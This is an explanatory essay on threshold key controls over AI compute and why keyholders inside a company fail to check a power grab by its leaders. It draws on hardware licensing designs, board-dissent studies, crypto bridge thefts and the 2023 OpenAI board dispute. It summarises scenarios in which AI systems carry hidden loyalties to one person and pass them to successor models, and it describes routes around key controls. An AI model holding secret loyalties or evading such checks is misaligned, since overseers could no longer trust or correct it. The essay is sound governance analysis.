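# Why keyholders inside an AI company cannot check a power grab by its own leaders

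## Keys, keyholders and the leaders they are meant to check

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. They train and run these models on very large clusters of specialised chips, whose processing power is called compute. Compute has become a popular target for controls, and *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, explains why. Frontier development needs enormous amounts of compute, and large clusters are hard to hide. A government can restrict access to chips in a way it cannot restrict algorithms, which anyone can copy. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

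Some proposals would put this compute under several keys, so that a very large training run could go ahead only if enough members of a fixed group approved it. Ansari's (2026) survey of twenty such mechanisms, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares the idea to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. The proposals that name approvers tend to name governments or regulators. A company could also give the keys to its own directors, officers, safety staff or trustees, hoping they would stop its leaders from misusing the compute.

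### What a key unlocks

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme called offline licensing, in which a licence is a cryptographic key that works as a temporary password and unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has done that much work, the licence expires, the chip shuts down or slows, and the operator has to request a new licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likens the arrangement to a pause button, because whoever grants the renewals can refuse the next one. A running cluster then stops or slows when its licences expire, without anyone having to find it and switch it off.

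A keyholder is a person or body whose approval a protected action technically or legally needs. A threshold rule requires approval from at least k of the n keyholders. Suppose a company gives keys to two directors, its head of safety, its head of security and an outside trustee, and requires any three of the five to approve a run. Three who agree can start the run over the objections of the other two. If three refuse, the run cannot start, because only two are left to approve it. Those three are a blocking group, a set of keyholders large enough to stop an action by refusing.

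If an action needs the approval of k out of n keyholders, the smallest group that can block it has n − k + 1 members. With five keyholders and a threshold of three, blocking takes three refusals. If the threshold is four, two refusals are enough, and if it is five, every keyholder has a veto. But a higher threshold also makes breakdowns more likely, since under a rule of five out of five, one lost key or one unreachable trustee halts the company's work. Ansari lists the unresponsive signatory among the problems that nobody has solved, along with the question of who selects the signatories. The arithmetic also assumes that the keyholders decide independently.

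### How a chip could enforce the rule

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed design for the hardware. Each chip would carry thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, scattered among the circuits that do the computing. Each block would perform a simple but essential operation, such as routing a packet of data left or right, and would stop when a stored usage allowance reached zero.

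The allowance starts at zero each time the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a fresh random number and sends it to an authoriser. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key kept elsewhere and returns the result as a licence. The block then checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer wired permanently into the silicon. If the signature is valid, the allowance goes up by a fixed amount, and each authorised operation reduces it by one. An old licence cannot be reused, because it matches only the number that the authoriser signed. Taking the chip apart reveals no secret either, because the main design stores none there.

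By Petrie's figures, a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of it. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

The paper discusses multiple keyholders only briefly. A thief who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, so Petrie proposes a quorum of independent parties who must cooperate to use it. Petrie suggests domestic regulators or the parties to an international agreement as authorisers, but treats who should authorise what as outside the paper's scope and leaves multi-party approval, as a way of governing chips, to future work. The design mainly guards against a well-funded clandestine group, and the ambitious version also guards against a hostile state, but the paper does not consider the chief executive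 of the company that owns the chips as an adversary.

That omission matters because an adversary inside the company could exploit two features of the design. First, a block checks whether a signature is valid, not who made it, so a key works equally well for whoever holds it next. Second, the licence covers a quantity of operations, whatever they compute. Petrie raises the possibility of licences tied to particular models or workloads, but in the basic design a keyholder would have to rely on someone else to learn what a run was for. Inside a company, that person probably reports to the leader.

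Experts also disagree about how soon such chips could exist. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found estimates for hardware verification ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Those estimates are for hardware that rival states could trust, a harder standard than one company would need for itself. A company could try a weaker version now in the software that schedules jobs on its clusters, but its administrators could presumably rewrite that software if told to.

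### Whether any company does this today

No frontier company is publicly known to run its compute under a threshold rule. In April 2026, Ansari wrote of multiparty control of training runs that "No prototype exists" and rated the idea speculative, the lowest of four grades. Someone may have built one since then, or in private, but the controls that Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly described are of other kinds.

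The closest parallel is Anthropic's rule for access to model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, a tier of protection for its more dangerous models, describes "two-party control". An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires after a limited period. This multi-key rule is in daily use, which is some evidence that researchers can work under one. However, it covers access to the weights and not the running of compute. And if several colleagues can act as the second person, an employee who is refused can ask another, so access is blocked only if all of them refuse.

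The ASL-3 standard also leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope, defining them as people who have standing access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That definition covers a chief executive who can request access. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, which announced the safeguards, promised further work on sophisticated insider threats. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of January 2027 for central records of all critical AI development, which AI would search for worrying behaviour by insiders. This surveillance is useful but gives nobody a veto. The public text, from which Anthropic has removed some sensitive details, includes no multi-key control of compute.

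OpenAI has a rule for pausing compute that is already running. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when automated monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run that summer while it gathered evidence on safety. But under this rule the machines keep running until somebody intervenes, whereas a threshold rule would keep them idle until enough keyholders approved. The monitoring is also designed to detect misbehaving models, and OpenAI describes no lock that would stop its leaders from ordering a restart.

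### The threat from a company's own leaders

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set out reasons to worry about the leaders of AI companies. They ask how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state, even an established democracy. A coup is the extreme case of a power grab, an attempt by a person or small group to gain power over a company, state or society beyond lawful limits. Their argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

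One route to a power grab is exclusive access to AI. As models become more dangerous, a company has good reasons to let fewer people use them at full strength. Those limits may not bind the chief executive, who could demand unmonitored use on grounds of productivity or legal liability. The chief executive can also steer computing power towards favoured projects. As AI takes over AI research, fewer human researchers need access. Eventually a few executives might direct a vast automated workforce whose abilities nobody else knows about. According to an April 2025 paper, no rule then required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

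The other route is a secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its users while working for one hidden person. According to the paper, it would have been very hard to build such a loyalty into a prominent model in 2025, because doing so took a lot of skilled labour and someone would notice. An executive with automated researchers would not need that labour. The first compromised generation of systems could build the same loyalty into the next, and so on, until compromised systems were working in governments and armies. Outside auditors might miss it because their own AI is weaker or because the company gives them too little access to the model and its training data.

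Forethought lists company leaders as likely plotters, along with heads of state and military officials. Company leaders are on the list because they already have authority over the people who build the systems, and they have ordinary business reasons to want AI that obeys them, long before any thought of a coup. Employees would find it hard to stop them. Forethought therefore wants security that is "robust to even the most senior insiders", and its suggestions include strong, independent boards and requiring permission from multiple parties for access to models without guardrails.

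This argument rests on incentives and expected capabilities, illustrated with invented scenarios. The report includes no case of an AI executive who has attempted a power grab. But the capabilities it assumes are getting closer. Anthropic says in its roadmap that it is plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers, including AI researchers.

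Running a huge AI workforce takes a great deal of compute, so keyholders could seriously hinder one by refusing to renew compute licences. Keys over compute would be less effective against secret loyalties. According to the paper, any fine-tuning, the smaller-scale retraining that technical staff do routinely, could turn a model against its original rules. A key that protects only the largest training runs would not prevent this.

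The authors also concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they recommend. They think the safeguards are still worth having, partly because many would-be plotters are opportunists who would act only if nothing stood in their way. If so, a veto has some value against opportunists, though it would fail against a determined leader, who could remove it.

### Who appoints whom

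Whether a leader could get rid of the veto depends on who holds the keys and who appointed the keyholders. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive chooses the other senior officers, such as the heads of finance, security or safety, sometimes with the board's consent, and those officers hire and manage the staff. Some AI companies have put a trust or a foundation near the top of this chain, but the rest is much the same.

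Safety decisions tend to follow the same line of authority. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for dangerous capabilities, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

Anyone in the chain who is given a key is an internal holder, meaning that their post, pay or authority comes from the company they are supposed to check. An external holder, such as a regulator, gets none of these from the company or its leaders. But internal holders are not all in the same position, because "the leader" can mean two different people.

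A chief executive without a controlling stake answers to the board, so a director who holds a key is checking someone the board can dismiss, while a head of safety who holds one is checking their own boss. A controlling shareholder is a person or group with enough votes to decide who sits on the board, sometimes through special shares that carry extra votes. The board cannot remove a controlling shareholder, so a director with a key is checking someone who can replace them. If the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive, the board may have the legal right to dismiss them from the job, but the dismissed executive can elect a new board that will reinstate them.

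Appointing power is the ability to choose, dismiss or replace the people who hold the keys. A threshold rule sets how many keyholders must agree, but not who has that power. The value of any key inside the company therefore depends on whether someone the leader can remove is able to veto the leader.

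## How the power to appoint and dismiss defeats a veto

A threshold rule stops a leader only if the leader cannot obtain enough signatures. A seat is dependent if the leader can replace or command the person who holds its key. If an action requires k signatures and d seats are dependent, the leader needs only k − d signatures from independent keyholders. Once d reaches k, the leader can act even if every independent keyholder objects.

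### Counting dependent seats

Take a panel of seven with a threshold of five, so that three refusals block a run. Suppose that everyone in a dependent seat signs when asked, and that each of the others refuses with probability 0.5, whatever their colleagues do. The chance of a block falls quickly as the number of dependent seats rises:

| Dependent seats | Independent signatures the leader needs | Chance of a block |
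|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 7 | 77% |
| 1 | 4 of 6 | 66% |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 of 4 | 31% |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 13% |
| 5 or more | none | 0% |

Seven people can answer yes or no in 128 equally likely ways. Fewer than three refuse in 29 of these (nobody in one, one person in seven, two people in 21). The other 99 block the run, which gives the 77%. With four dependent seats, all three independent members must refuse to block the run, and the chance of that is one in eight.

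Even 77% is probably too high for a panel of insiders, because they do not decide independently. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025), which models similar panels for blockchain networks, warns that keyholders may collude, or that the same coercion or hack may compromise several of them. Insiders at one company also share a boss and usually a financial interest in the share price. Suppose the leader's pressure works half the time, and each of the seven then refuses with probability 0.1. When it fails, each refuses with probability 0.9. Each keyholder still refuses half the time on average, but the chance of a block drops to 51% because the seven now tend to refuse or comply together.

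### What replacement does to the odds

These figures all describe a single vote, but a leader who can appoint and dismiss keyholders can hold another. Suppose four keyholders comply and three refuse, which leaves the leader one signature short. The leader dismisses a refuser, appoints someone else and asks again. If each newcomer complies with probability 0.25, which makes newcomers less likely to comply than the original panel, the leader needs an average of 1/0.25 = 4 appointments to get the fifth signature. The chance that the veto still holds is 32% after four appointments and about 6% after ten.

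More generally, if c keyholders already comply and each newcomer complies with probability q, the leader needs (k − c)/q appointments on average. With q at 0.25, replacing a panel that refused unanimously would take twenty appointments. That value of q favors the veto, because the leader chooses the candidates and can sound them out beforehand. If half of them comply, the twenty appointments fall to ten, and the four in the earlier example fall to two.

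A veto only delays a leader who can replace the keyholders. It defeats a power grab only if replacing them takes longer than the leader has to carry out the grab, and how long replacement takes depends on procedure. A leader who must wait for an annual meeting to fill each seat may lose years, but one who can dismiss all three refusers and appoint three successors in an afternoon has a 58% chance that at least one successor signs.

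Compute licences can shorten the delay further. If a running cluster's licence has 30 days left and replacing each keyholder takes a week, the leaders can replace all four in 28 days without the machines stopping.

A leader who controls the rules does not even need to find compliant people among the existing keyholders. If the rule requires a fixed five signatures, the leader can add five seats, fill them with loyalists and ignore refusals from all seven original keyholders. If it requires five-sevenths of the panel, the leader must add 18 seats, which is harder but still possible. The leader could also lower the threshold to four, or rewrite the appointment rule to take over seats that outsiders used to fill. Anyone who can change n, k or the appointment rule can ensure that d is at least k, so every seat is in effect dependent, even if its current occupant has never taken orders from anyone.

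### Dismissal and restructuring

A leader may seldom have to dismiss anyone, because keyholders know they could be dismissed for refusing. The best evidence comes from China, where listed companies have had to publish their independent directors' votes since 2004. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (2016), Jiang, Wan and Zhao studied these votes from 2004 to 2012 and found dissent in only about 0.6% of board meetings.

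The study then compared directors who voted on the same proposal. Chinese directors can serve two terms, so only those in their first term risk losing a reappointment. When a board split, its independent directors dissented 34% of the time on average, and being in the first term lowered that probability by about five percentage points. First-term directors had some reason for caution, because companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters and 55.6% of non-dissenters, though some of the dissenters may have wanted to leave.

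*Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2015) found that directors of listed Chinese companies were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left, or in the last 60 days before either they or the chair left.

These studies cover one country and ordinary business, such as acquisitions and loans to related companies. They show that the power to appoint people makes them more compliant, but not how large that effect would be in a power grab. In that case, a keyholder would have far stronger reasons to refuse, and the leader would have far stronger reasons to punish a refusal.

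Restructuring removes the whole panel at once. Blockchain networks have the longest public record of threshold rules, because many of them have a "security council" of keyholders that approves changes to the network's software. One of these networks, Scroll, had a council of twelve, nine of whom had to approve a change. Scroll's own team had chosen the members. But according to L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026), a review by a group that monitors such networks, most members checked each upgrade for themselves and often found mistakes in the team's instructions.

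The team then abolished the council by its own decision. L2BEAT thinks the network's token holders should have voted on the change, with a delay of at least 30 days instead of the standard seven. L2BEAT reports no sign of a power grab and doesn't say whether the members had to sign their own removal. But the case shows that careful, competent keyholders can lose their keys without having done anything wrong if the body they check can abolish their role.

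### Withholding information, and pay

A leader can also leave every keyholder in place and keep them from knowing what they are signing. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why this works. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In its model, a principal has the right to decide and an agent proposes projects. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e. An informed principal picks the project they like best. An uninformed principal approves whatever the agent suggests, because the suggestion is better on average than doing nothing and a blind choice could be worse. The agent therefore controls the outcome with probability (1 − E)e, without having any right to decide.

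In a veto, the keyholder is the principal and the leader is the agent, even though the leader has the higher rank, because the leader proposes the run and knows what it is for. If the keyholder discovers the truth about one request in five, the right to refuse makes no difference to the other four.

Aghion and Tirole also find that overload and urgency make rubber-stamping more likely. A principal with too many decisions has little time to study each. In their model of urgency, the principal starts checking only when the proposal arrives, and each day of checking uses up a day of the product's useful life. The shorter that life, the sooner the principal gives up and approves, and a principal who trusts the agent enough does not check at all. The leader of an AI company largely controls both the number of requests and the deadlines.

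L2BEAT sees the same danger for security councils, where an attacker could stage an emergency to rush members into signing. The council of Arbitrum, another blockchain network, takes at least 24 hours on average to act because nearly all its members check proposals with their own tools. Managers of ordinary companies have subtler methods. *Network centrality and dissent voting by directors on boards* cites a finding by Xiao, Sun and Weng that managers can reduce public dissent by manipulating reported earnings.

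The model understates a keyholder's power to refuse because it assumes that even a project chosen for the agent's benefit leaves the principal no worse off than no project. Aghion and Tirole note that if some project would cause a loss, an uninformed principal can withhold approval until the agent produces verifiable evidence that the proposed project is not the harmful one. A keyholder guarding against a power grab is in that position. A keyholder who thinks that one request in a thousand conceals a grab should refuse all unexplained requests if the harm from a grab would be more than 999 times the benefit of an honest run.

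This policy is good in principle, but it needs evidence that the keyholder can verify, and the people inside a company who could verify it mostly work for the leader. A keyholder who refused every unexplained request would also delay a lot of legitimate work, giving the leader a respectable reason to replace them.

Pay can make the other routes unnecessary. Aghion and Tirole extend their model to an agent who cares about money as well as the private benefits of a project. The agent keeps choosing the project they prefer until the wage is worth at least as much to them as the private benefit. From then on, they always recommend what the principal wants. A leader who pays a keyholder can buy agreement this way without offering a bribe. A large holding of company shares could be enough if the run would raise their price. The model leaves out conscience and criminal law, so it probably overstates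 how easily money would buy a signature for something plainly illegal. It fits better where the keyholder has doubts about a run but no proof.

### Two thefts from shared keys

The remaining route is to bypass the keyholders. Whoever controls the machines that store the keys, or the system that issues them, can produce valid signatures without the keyholders. Two cryptocurrency cases show how control that looks shared can depend on one company or person. Both involve a bridge, a service that holds customers' deposits on one blockchain and issues equivalent tokens on another.

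The Ronin bridge served the online game Axie Infinity. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that held the bridge's keys. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of them, and the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's token holders, ran another. Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company's account of the theft, says that in November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, the DAO allowed it to sign some transactions on the DAO's behalf. This gave Sky Mavis access to a fifth signature. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

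On 23 March 2022 attackers got into Sky Mavis's systems by tricking one employee. They took control of the company's four validators and used the old permission to get the DAO's signature, then withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token pegged to the dollar. According to UPI (2022), the FBI valued the theft at $620 million and attributed it to North Korean hackers. Sky Mavis noticed six days later, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether.

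Sky Mavis formally had four dependent seats and needed one independent signature to reach the threshold of five, but in practice it could produce all five signatures, and so could anyone who broke into its systems. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) says that Sky Mavis had chosen the low threshold because some validators kept falling behind the network, which is the familiar trade-off between safety and avoiding breakdowns. On discovering the theft, the company raised the threshold to eight, and two days later it replaced all its own validators. These repairs were sensible, but they also show how quickly the company could change the threshold and replace keys, and the alert mentions no vote by the other validators.

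Multichain, another bridge, failed in a simpler way, because one account controlled every piece of its key. It used multi-party computation, a technique in which several machines each hold a piece of a key and produce a signature together, so that no machine ever has the whole key. The Fantom Foundation, a customer, later told a court that Multichain's user terms promised machines "incapable of one-person control". In May 2023 Chinese police detained the chief executive. According to Multichain's own statement, which Binance carried that July, staff then found that the operators' access to the machines no longer worked and that every machine ran under the chief executive's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could enter.

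On 7 July 2023 somebody moved the bridge's assets out. The High Court of Singapore, in *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), put the amount at more than $127 million. The Fantom Foundation estimated the losses across all affected blockchains at over $210 million. The court did not decide who was responsible. Multichain took no part in the case, so the facts in the judgment come mainly from Fantom.

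Neither case shows a leader overriding a refusal, because nobody asked the keyholders to agree. Outsiders robbed Ronin, and nobody has established who moved the money at Multichain or why. Theft is also quicker than a training run. A few signatures moved the money permanently, whereas a large run lasts for weeks and might need new licences along the way, so six days of inattention would have mattered less.

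But a leader could find a forgotten permission more easily than the Ronin attackers, who had to search a system they did not know. A chief executive could ask an employee for a list of such permissions, or have a new one created and call it a backup.

### What a losing veto can still achieve

There is a good case for installing a veto even if the leader can eventually defeat it. To get past people who refuse, the leader has to dismiss staff, change rules or tamper with machines, and each step takes time, leaves evidence and may alarm someone outside. Forethought's argument about opportunists also applies, since some leaders would not attempt a power grab if they first had to sack the head of safety.

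The Chinese voting records support this argument. Jiang and colleagues found that 92% of the proposals that drew dissent passed anyway, so dissent rarely stopped anything. But press coverage of the company rose to more than four times its normal level in the week of a dissent, and its share price fell by up to 2.6% on average. Banks lent it less afterwards, and the securities regulator nearly always opened an investigation. The dissenters later gained more seats on other boards, which partly made up for losing the old one.

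There are also signs that the prospect of dissent deters managers. First-term directors dissent less than second-term directors on the same board, but the gap disappears in comparisons across companies. The paper's explanation is that managers bring fewer dubious proposals to directors who are ready to oppose them. If this is right, a veto may have deterred some dubious proposals even if nobody has ever used it.

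Much of this depended on a law that made companies publish the votes promptly, and on a regulator that read them. Votes in American boardrooms stay private. A keyholder at an AI company who refused to sign might be dismissed before anyone outside heard of the refusal, and the company could call the dismissal part of a reorganisation. A leader who expects soon to be beyond the reach of banks and investors will also care less about bad publicity than one who needs them next year.

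The warning is therefore most useful if there is already a way for it to reach outsiders. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record that the company writes before it acts on a decision and that an outside supervisor reads in full. The record would state who objected and who overrode them. The public version would omit the objectors' names so that a junior employee could object without suffering for it. With such a record, even a veto that lasted a week would give outsiders a week to act, provided that a week is long enough and that they have some power to use.

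### Tests of a working veto

A veto meant to stop a leader, not merely to slow one down, has to pass four tests. First, the leader must be unable to remove the keyholder, either by dismissal or by rewriting the rules that create the seat. On a panel that mixes insiders and outsiders, enough members to block a decision must be protected in this way. Someone other than the leader should still be able to remove them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which raised the idea of sharing the "start switch" for large training runs, warned that each party with a veto could gain enormous power, and a keyholder whom nobody can dismiss holds that power unchecked.

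The keyholder must also be able to learn what the action is from a source the leader does not control, and early enough to refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise hold that control requires information, authority, independence and time. Time is easy to overlook when drafting a rule, but a keyholder who has full access to the facts and only an hour to read them will probably sign.

The key must also be necessary. At Ronin, the Axie DAO's separate key was not, because Sky Mavis's systems could produce its signature. At Scroll, software upgrades needed the council's approval, but the team could change operating settings without it. Over six days the team raised two fee settings this way, and users overpaid heavily. The council had neither the task nor the tools to monitor these changes. An AI company could easily leave a similar gap by requiring keyholders' approval only for training runs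 above a certain size.

A drill would expose many such gaps. Enough keyholders to block a harmless run would refuse it, and the company's administrators would then try to start it anyway while an outsider watched. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop "a claim, not a fact" until somebody has used or tested it.

Finally, someone has to enforce the refusal. Hardware can do part of this if the leader cannot reprogram it. Otherwise, people with power over the leader, such as a court or a regulator, have to act before the harm is done. The Fantom Foundation won its case against Multichain, but by July 2024, when the High Court assessed what Multichain owed it at about $2.2 million, the money had been gone for a year and the company had no significant assets left. Even a board that acts in time may be unable to make its decision last. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive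 in November 2023, and he was back within days.

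## Boards of directors and the attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

A board of directors has more formal power than any other keyholder a company could choose from among its own people, because it can dismiss the chief executive, normally by majority vote and without proving misconduct. In 2023 OpenAI's board also had no shareholders who could replace it, because it governed a nonprofit. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the for-profit company the nonprofit controlled, but had no vote.

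Directors usually lack information. Most have other jobs and meet only a few times a year. They rarely have their own staff, so they learn about the company from the chief executive and from reports by the chief executive's subordinates. A director who doubts a report has to ask those same subordinates whether it is true.

### How a chief executive shapes a board

Chief executives also influence who joins the board. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models how this happens. In the model, nobody knows at first how able a chief executive is. The directors learn something from early results, and they replace the chief executive if those results are bad enough. Otherwise they bargain with the chief executive over pay and over who will fill vacant seats. A chief executive with good results is hard to replace, so the directors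 make concessions and people friendlier to the chief executive join the board. The new board then investigates the chief executive less and is less likely to find grounds for dismissal.

It follows that a board tends to become less independent the longer a successful chief executive stays, even if no director acts foolishly. It also follows that independent boards are more likely to dismiss chief executives for poor results.

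In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Coles, Daniel and Naveen looked for this effect in large American listed companies between 1996 and 2010. They counted directors who joined after the current chief executive took office as co-opted. The larger the co-opted share of a board, the higher the chief executive's pay and the weaker the link between poor performance and the chief executive's dismissal. Formal independence was a poor guide to how closely a board monitored its chief executive. The share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive took office was a better guide.

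The correlation may partly reflect ability, since good chief executives stay longer and so outlast more of their directors. But it is consistent with the Chinese evidence that directors dissent more freely once the chair who appointed them has left.

By this measure, OpenAI's board did better than most. Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman, only Helen Toner had joined after he became chief executive in 2019.

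### Four votes out of six

The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders: Toner, a policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. A majority needed four votes. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote against themselves, so the other four all had to agree to remove Altman.

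Much of what the public knows about the board's decision comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company and its leaders. A jury decided the case in OpenAI's favour in 2026, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The witnesses testified under oath, though most of them had their own conduct to defend.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year", according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of his pretrial testimony in October 2025. He had not proposed it because it was not feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. Then several directors left in quick succession, for various reasons, and those friendly with Altman no longer held a majority. The board had always had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but that power became usable more or less by accident.

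The power to remove Altman could easily have become unusable again, because replacing any one of the four with an ally of his would have left his opponents with three votes out of six. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes extracts from Toner's deposition that describe an attempt to remove D'Angelo in April 2023. Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because Quora sold access to AI models from several companies. Toner replied that this did not meet the definition of a conflict that the directors had agreed. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo was causing communication problems as both a customer and a director. Toner came to think that the two were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had become a more active director.

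Toner's seat on the board came into question that October, after she published an article criticising OpenAI and praising Anthropic. Sutskever thought the article was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and he testified that at one point he supported removing her or asking her to leave. McCauley testified that Altman had falsely claimed she had said Toner should obviously go.

The directors were also arguing over new members. They considered four AI safety researchers. By Toner's account, Altman mostly proposed people from commercial start-ups, stalled, and contributed significantly to a deadlock. He also suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, a former director whom he expected to rejoin the board, but dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected. The dispute over new members was the kind of bargaining over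 vacancies that Hermalin and Weisbach model, except that neither side gave way.

### What the directors knew, and from whom

The directors often found things out late or by chance. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch through social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). At a dinner, D'Angelo heard questions about a venture fund that carried OpenAI's name. He emailed the board to ask how the fund worked, and the replies revealed that Altman owned it. Altman had not disclosed this, although he counted as an independent director on the ground that he had no financial interest in OpenAI.

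Safety reviews were another source of tension. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account of the affair, Altman told the board at a meeting in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three contested enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

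McCauley confirmed this as one of six incidents behind the dismissal. Another was a test of GPT-4 in India that the committee had not reviewed and Altman had not disclosed. The other four were the ChatGPT launch, the remark about Toner, the stalled search for a safety expert and a claim that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, the former technology chief, Mira Murati, also testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to bypass the safety committee.

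Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and attributed some of the trouble to misunderstandings (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

The directors had no investigators, so they depended on the few executives who were willing to talk. Sutskever took his worries to Toner, and the outside directors asked him for screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it in a self-deleting email and did not include Altman, because he believed Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions about him] disappear".

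Sutskever's deposition also shows that some of the evidence was weak. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever repeated her account of why Altman had left an earlier job, which she had heard from another executive, without checking it with that executive. The memo suggested people for the board to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. He admitted that he had not really known whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the safety review or whether Altman had opposed one. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

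The complaints may still have been true. Murati had been making similar ones since at least September 2022, when she gave Altman a written list, and she stood by them under oath. But the board was about to dismiss a popular chief executive on a case that relied heavily on one of his deputies, and she had not promised to defend that case.

### From dismissal to return

On Thursday 16 November 2023 the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reconstructed the following days from testimony and text messages. On Friday the board announced the dismissal and accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company the same day.

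Over the weekend, colleagues and leaders across the industry spoke up for Altman. OpenAI's executives warned the directors at a meeting that the company would be destroyed unless he returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Her answer, though it sounds reckless, follows from a charter that puts humanity's benefit above the company's survival. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

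On the Saturday or Sunday, the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Sutskever testified that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, and that he joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders. He recalled that Anthropic's side was excited, that there were practical obstacles he could not describe, and that the talks ended very quickly. He was "very unhappy" about the idea and thought the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all.

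Toner disputes this. According to the Marketing AI Institute, she wrote publicly that she had not arranged the call and that Sutskever was wrong about the others' support. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports that at the trial she called a merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The directors also considered making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Whatever each director wanted, the talks suggest that by then they saw few ways to keep the company alive without Altman.

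On Sunday the directors were also negotiating over Altman's return. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree on an arrangement, and that Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had rejected it. Murati, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive two days earlier, had by then moved to rehire Altman. The board instead issued a statement standing by its decision to remove him, saying that his lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. It replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

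Early on Monday Microsoft announced a new AI research team under Altman, and Nadella offered to hire every OpenAI employee into it. In a letter, employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. More than 750 people, nearly the whole company, signed within days. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

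Sutskever's change of mind was not the vote that reversed the decision. After the board removed Altman and Brockman, it had four members, and the other three, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, had not signed anything. If a simple majority was still enough, they could have kept Altman out indefinitely. On Sunday night Murati had told him that sending them the staff letter "wouldn't matter", because they did not care if everyone quit. Yet on Tuesday 21 November they agreed to his return.

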